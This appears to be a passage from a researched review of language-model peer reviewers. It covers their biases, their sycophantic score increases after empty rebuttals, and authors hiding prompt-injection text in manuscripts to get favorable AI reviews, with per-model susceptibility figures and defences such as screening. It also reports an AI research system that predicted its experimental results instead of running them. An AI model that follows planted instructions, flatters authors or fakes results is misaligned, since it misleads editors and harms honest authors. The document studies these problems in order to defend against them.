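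Model reviewers may therefore be fairer than human referees to authors who write in a second language. None of these studies of referees varied how confidently a paper stated its claims, so they can't show whether referees penalize caution as models do. Researchers could test this by giving referees confident and cautious versions of the same papers. Hatzel and colleagues propose a similar test for edited papers, because only human reviews of both versions could show whether the edits actually improved the papers.

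### Confident rebuttals

Wang and colleagues also tested how models respond to rebuttals. After Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 had reviewed the 100 ICLR papers, each received a confident reply that contradicted its criticisms but offered no new evidence. Scores rose by 0.42 points for Gemini and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. The article reports that no score fell, but it gives two figures for how often scores rose, 81% of papers in one place and 89% of cases in another.

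Random variation between reviews can't explain this, since it would have lowered some scores. However, the experiment didn't include rebuttals with good evidence, so it can't show whether the models distinguish a good reply from an empty one or raise their scores whenever an author objects.

Human referees change their reviews much less often. According to figures cited in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, 75% to 81% of reviews at ICLR stay the same after the rebuttal. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that rebuttals mostly affect borderline papers, and that replies backed by evidence are more likely to raise a score than vague ones. Referees' changes also depend strongly on the other referees' scores, so they aren't responding only to the authors' arguments. Some referees probably ignore rebuttals that should have changed their minds.

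Yielding to rebuttals seems to make model reviewers' judgments worse. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) found that their model reviewers consistently performed worse after rebuttal rounds, and suggested sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, as a possible cause. A conference that used model scores could keep those from before the rebuttal and let an area chair decide whether the authors had answered the criticism.

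### Do model reviewers favor AI-written papers?

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* looks for such a preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Sharma, Joachims and Dean used the word-frequency method described earlier and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if more than 15% of its text appeared to come from a model. The average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were:

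| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews to papers written with and without AI assistance, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. This apparent favoritism shrank to 0.10 points when the researchers compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). They then sorted the papers into four quality bands by the score from one human review, which they left out of the comparison, and found no significant favoritism in any band.

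Most of AI-assisted reviews' apparent preference for AI-assisted papers came from leniency toward weak papers. AI-assisted reviews rated papers in the lowest band 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but rated good papers about the same. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest band and 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited more from this leniency than other papers did.

The same effect was stronger when GPT-4o wrote the reviews without a person involved. In a sample of all ICLR 2025 submissions, GPT-4o's scores exceeded human reviewers' scores by 0.63 points more for AI-assisted papers than for human-written ones. For accepted papers, this difference was about zero. But GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. A program that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would score human-written papers 1.38 points above the human reviews in the table and AI-assisted papers 2.35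 points above them, so it would seem to favor AI-assisted papers by almost a full point.

A real preference could still exist. The four quality bands contained only 333 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a separate regression analysis found a significant preference of about 0.5 points for mid-quality papers. The word-frequency method also misclassifies many individual reviews, which makes any true difference look smaller. The study mostly covers people who had some help from a model, so it can't show how a model would review papers written entirely by a model.

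In a simulation, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025, *LLM-REVal*) took 100 real ICLR submissions, had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics, and had a DeepSeek model review them all. The AI-written papers received an average score of 6.21 and the human ones 5.94. The acceptance threshold was 6, so this small difference led the reviewer to accept 78% of the AI-written papers but only 49% of the human ones. The preference also appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing.

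To save time, the system that wrote the AI papers had predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, a serious fault that no reviewer could see. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) asks in its subtitle whether a research agent can write convincing but unsound papers that fool model reviewers. In this simulation, the system's papers usually did fool them.

Human judges didn't share the model's preference for AI-written papers. Li and colleagues asked them to compare 15 pairs of papers, and the judges chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. This is weak evidence because there were so few pairs, and the researchers had picked the ones with the largest score differences, which are likely to include the model's worst mistakes.

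Style explains at least part of the model's preference. When a model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This gain of 0.25 points is about the same as Yang and colleagues found for a single rewrite.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

Developers of automated research systems need a cheap way to judge the resulting papers, and some have built model reviewers to do it. The best known belongs to the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities that comes up with ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Chris Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, tested the first version of the reviewer on 500 ICLR 2022 papers, and its verdicts matched the conference's 70% of the time.

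Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a newer version. It writes five reviews of a paper according to NeurIPS's guidelines, then acts as an area chair and decides whether to accept it. They compared its decisions with ICLR's, separately for papers from before and after its model's training cutoff. For the human baseline, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees:

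| | NeurIPS committees | Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. For the 2025 papers, the model reviewer's shares are 83% and 48%, which average about 66%. Sakana AI says on this basis that the reviewer "matches human performance". But the committees reached the same average with the opposite errors. They rejected many good papers, while the model reviewer accepted about half of the bad ones.

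This matters because conferences reject most papers. If a conference accepts 30 of 100 submissions, the reviewer would accept about 25 of those 30 and 36 of the other 70, so only 41% of the papers it accepts would be ones the conference accepted. A second committee with the error rates in the table would accept about 14 of the 30 and 12 of the others, which raises the share to 55%. For the older papers, the reviewer's overall accuracy was 65%, no better than rejecting every paper.

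Yamada and colleagues used this reviewer to measure the AI Scientist's progress, and found that papers written by newer language models scored higher. The research may well have improved, but the newer models may also have been better at writing in a style that the reviewer scores highly. In a more convincing test with human referees, the team picked three of the system's papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR 2025, whose referees knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

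### When models write, review and revise

A model reviewer can be good at comparing different papers but a poor guide to revising one. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent parts, the paper's quality and how well its text fits the model's preferences. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point across different papers and fit has one of 0.4, then quality accounts for 1/(1 + 0.16), or 86%, of the variation in scores, and the model appears to judge papers very well.

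Now suppose that an author writes eight drafts of one paper and submits the one that the model scores highest. The drafts all report the same research, so their quality varies much less, say with a standard deviation of 0.2, while their fit to the model's preferences still varies by 0.4. Quality now accounts for only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or 20%, of the variance in scores. If scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of eight drafts will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 1.42 × √0.20, or 0.64 points. Only a fifth of that gain, 0.13 points, comes from higher quality.

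Hatzel and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers usually validate a model reviewer by comparing its scores with referees' scores across many papers, before any author has tailored a paper to it. Close agreement on that test doesn't show that the scores will stay meaningful once authors revise their papers to raise them.

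The problem is smaller if the system that revises papers can also do research. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a system that responds to reviews by changing code, running new experiments and rewriting the text. They tested it on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, for five rounds each. Scores rose more when the system received a fresh AI review each round than when it only had a fixed instruction to review its own work. Scores from a separate model reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, also rose. The gains therefore didn't come only from fitting the papers to one reviewer's quirks, though the two reviewers could still share some preferences.

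The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out (85.3%), but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea, partly because it had to keep each paper's central contribution. If researchers relied heavily on such tools, conferences could receive many well-executed papers with unremarkable ideas, and a model reviewer that judges novelty poorly would struggle to distinguish them from important ones.

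Li and colleagues simulated repeated selection by a model. They had a model revise the rejected papers in response to their AI reviews and submit them again, for up to six rounds in total. Human judges found that the revisions made improvements on 81 of the 174 criticisms that editing could address. But every AI-written paper had been accepted by the third round, while 5% of the human papers were still being rejected after the sixth, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024.

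The low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about subjects such as bias, risk, adversarial attacks and limitations. Human papers scored lower the more negative words their abstracts contained, but AI-written papers, whose abstracts stayed positive in tone even on these subjects, scored higher. Tone may have lowered the model's scores more than subject did. Either way, researchers who used this reviewer to decide what to submit would learn to avoid critical work or to describe it in more positive terms.

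A venue run entirely by models would have no outside check on such preferences. Wang and colleagues mention the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025 (Agents4Science), which planned to have AI systems as both the main authors and the referees. Such a conference is useful for studying what models produce and approve of, but acceptance there can't by itself show that a paper is good. If the models that write papers and the models that review them have learned the same idea of a good paper, scores can keep rising without the research improving. Organizers could detect this by having human referees read a random sample of accepted and rejected papers, or by repeating some of the experiments.

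## Instructions to the model hidden in manuscripts

Authors can also try to get a more favorable AI review by hiding instructions in the manuscript, in text that human readers don't see but a model reads and may follow. In July 2025, reporters discovered that some authors had used such text to ask AI reviewers for praise.

### What reporters found

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints on arXiv, most of them in computer science. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, Nature independently found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nature's count of institutions is probably higher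 because it wasn't limited to lead authors. The practice may have spread from a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested it to authors who were getting harsh AI reviews.

A KAIST professor who had co-written one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from ICML. KAIST said it hadn't known about the practice, didn't tolerate it, and would write guidelines on the use of AI. A Waseda professor defended the practice. Several other papers were pulled from conferences.

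Nobody knows how common hidden instructions are. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for known phrases and found them in 18 papers on arXiv, but in none on four other preprint servers or among published papers. Such a search misses any wording the searcher hasn't thought of. Lin adds in a later version that authors could include the text during review and remove it before publication. ICML, which could check the submissions themselves, found a handful of cases among the papers it accepted for 2025.

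Hidden instructions have since turned up outside computer science. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found one in a preprint whose journal version no longer contained it. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted a biomechanics journal article that contained hidden instructions. The article had breached the publisher's editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

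### Was the text a trap?

The Waseda professor told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal who had once received a review obviously written by AI, had some sympathy for the authors. He argued that referees who use AI aren't playing fair and that a negative AI review can damage a researcher's career. The complaint is reasonable because undeclared AI reviews are common and authors who suspect one can rarely prove it.

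But the instructions were poor traps. Lin points out that a real trap would expose the use of a model without helping the author, whereas all 18 instructions in the sample asked for something that favored the paper. A favorable review is also poor evidence of cheating, because honest referees write them too. To catch anyone, the author would have to report the referee and risk losing a good review. Lin adds that authors who use this defence get a better review if nobody notices the text, and can say it was a test if somebody does.

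Conference organizers can also hide text in manuscripts to detect reviews written with language models, as ICML and NeurIPS did in 2026. Their text gave no author an advantage, but even neutral text can cause harm. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says he initially rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. The organizers could explain to referees that the text was theirs, but they couldn't do so for text that an author had hidden privately.

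The trap defence also fails if a conference officially uses AI reviews, because the only reviewer the hidden text could then mislead is a permitted one. A referee's misconduct doesn't excuse an author's either. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares a hidden instruction to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the referee isn't supposed to accept it. If the instruction works, an honest author can lose a place at the conference.

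### Why it can work, and how often it does

A language model receives the referee's request and the manuscript as one stream of text. A person who finds a note in a paper asking for a good review knows that the author wrote it and has no right to give orders, but a model has to infer this from the text. Developers train models to follow the user's requests and treat documents as material to work on. This is a learned tendency, not a barrier built into the program, so a model sometimes treats instructions in the paper as part of its task.

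In tests, the effect of hidden instructions has ranged from almost none to near-complete control of the score. Lin cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which hidden text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and found minor to substantial effects.

Li and colleagues also had each of the 12 models in their comparison review every paper again with a hidden instruction added. They then looked at the papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. Pooling their three sets of papers gives these results for nine of the models:

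| Model | Released | Papers whose score rose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 77% |

OpenAI's newer models resisted hidden instructions much better than its older ones, but Google's showed no improvement over almost a year, so a model's release date is a poor guide to whether it can be manipulated. The score increases were also large for the susceptible models. All three Gemini models raised the scores of about two-thirds of these papers to at least 8, while GPT-5.4 did so for less than 2%.

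The hidden text could have almost no effect on the most resistant models, because scores also change when a model reviews the same paper twice. In Hatzel and colleagues' control test, scores often rose with no edits. Li and colleagues set the models to be as consistent as possible, which reduces this variation but may not remove it. The same problem affects their finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer negative remarks about 39% of the papers. If the hidden text had no effect, we would still expect fewer negative remarks in somewhat under half of the second reviews, since some would have the same number.

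The main test used one fixed instruction, so a low figure doesn't show that a model would resist other instructions. Susceptibility also depended on the papers and the rating scale. The same instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's scores for 96% of the low-rated NeurIPS 2022 papers but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025.

Building a model into a larger program doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to hidden instructions. Teo and colleagues found that hidden text strongly influenced every review system they tested. Their own system, which reads each paper in three passes, flagged the planted text in only 8 of 50 papers.

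Asking the model to be critical may help a little. In Lin's brief test, the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to scrutinize weaknesses, and hidden text could still change its reviews substantially.

### What the rules can do

In July 2025, ICML declared that hiding text to get a favorable AI review is scientific misconduct, while hiding text only to detect the use of a model is acceptable. It had learned of the problem after making its decisions for that year. When it found hidden instructions in accepted papers, it reported the papers to its oversight committee and board but didn't reject them, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel.

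ICML's rules for 2026 are harsher. *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt to manipulate a model through text inserted in a paper. ICML may reject every submission by anyone who co-wrote an offending paper, even if they didn't know about the text, and may give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that this puts extra responsibility on the leaders of research groups, who could lose all their papers because of one co-author. This gives senior researchers a strong reason to check what their groups submit, but students who had nothing to do with the offending paper can also have their work rejected because they share a co-author with it.

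ICLR treats a hidden instruction that produces a favorable AI review as collusion between the author and the referee, and holds both responsible. "Collusion" is an odd word for this, since a referee who pastes in a model's output may not know about the instruction, but the referee is still responsible for submitting the review. The author violates ICLR's code of ethics just by making the attempt, even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

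Clear rules against hidden instructions remove the excuse that nobody had forbidden them. That excuse was once plausible. Philosophy News quotes an author who did not know hidden text was a problem until a conference rejected the paper for misconduct. South Korea also has guidelines that ban hidden instructions, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). But rules don't make a model harder to mislead, and they deter only authors who think they might be caught.

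### What screening can do

Lin recommends that journals screen manuscripts automatically when authors submit them. The simplest screen looks for suspicious phrases, but like Lin's own search, it finds only phrases that someone thought to look for.

A better method is to compare the text a person sees with the text a model reads. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that extracts the text stored in a file, then uses text recognition to read the same part of the page as displayed. If the two differ, the file may contain hidden text, whatever that text's wording. Researchers had already proposed a similar check for web pages that hide text to rank higher in search engines. PhantomLint worked against every hiding method its developers tested, but they could only test methods they knew about.

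A mismatch isn't proof of misconduct, because text recognition makes mistakes, especially with equations, and a file can contain invisible text for innocent reasons. If hidden instructions are rare, most alarms could be false even with an accurate tool. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) therefore proposes a procedure in which a person inspects mismatches. The procedure also removes known kinds of hidden text before any model or referee sees the paper, and records what it removed.

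Removing hidden text from a manuscript before sending it out also protects referees who use a model without permission, because they upload the cleaned version. It can't protect someone who gives a model the preprint from a public server. A conference that adds its own hidden text to catch referees who use models would have to add it after screening, or the screen would flag every paper.

### Keeping scores and decisions with people

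A conference can limit the damage by not letting models score papers or decide which to accept. In AAAI's pilot, for example, the model gave no scores, so a hidden instruction couldn't have raised one. It could still have made the model leave out a serious criticism, and a senior committee member can't easily notice the omission. Human referees who write their reviews before seeing the AI review are a better safeguard, since they may raise the problem themselves.

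This safeguard doesn't work against undeclared use of models. If a referee secretly submits a model's review and score, the conference counts both as human. Suppose a hidden instruction raises one of a paper's four scores by 2.65 points, the average increase in the study by Ye and colleagues. The paper's mean score then rises by 0.66 points, enough to change the decision on many borderline papers.

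### Persuasion without hidden text

These defences do little against an author who rewrites the visible text to get a higher score from a model. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording only the abstract raised scores by up to 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The rewording didn't require knowing which model would review the paper.

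GPT-5.4 Mini's result is particularly worrying because hidden instructions mostly didn't affect the same model in Li and colleagues' test, where they never raised its scores to 8 or above. The two studies used different papers and measures, so we can't compare the sizes of the effects directly. But a model can evidently learn to ignore instructions in a paper and still be swayed by the paper's claims about itself. We can't train it to ignore those claims too, because it has to read them to review the paper.

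Screening can't help either, since the visible page and the stored text match. ICML's ban on text crafted to manipulate models could cover a reworded abstract, but the organizers would have to prove the author's intent. Authors are supposed to present their work persuasively, and Gal finds the rewritten abstracts hard to tell apart from ordinarily edited ones. A conference can still test its model reviewer on original and reworded versions of the same papers before using it, and give its scores less weight if they change a lot.
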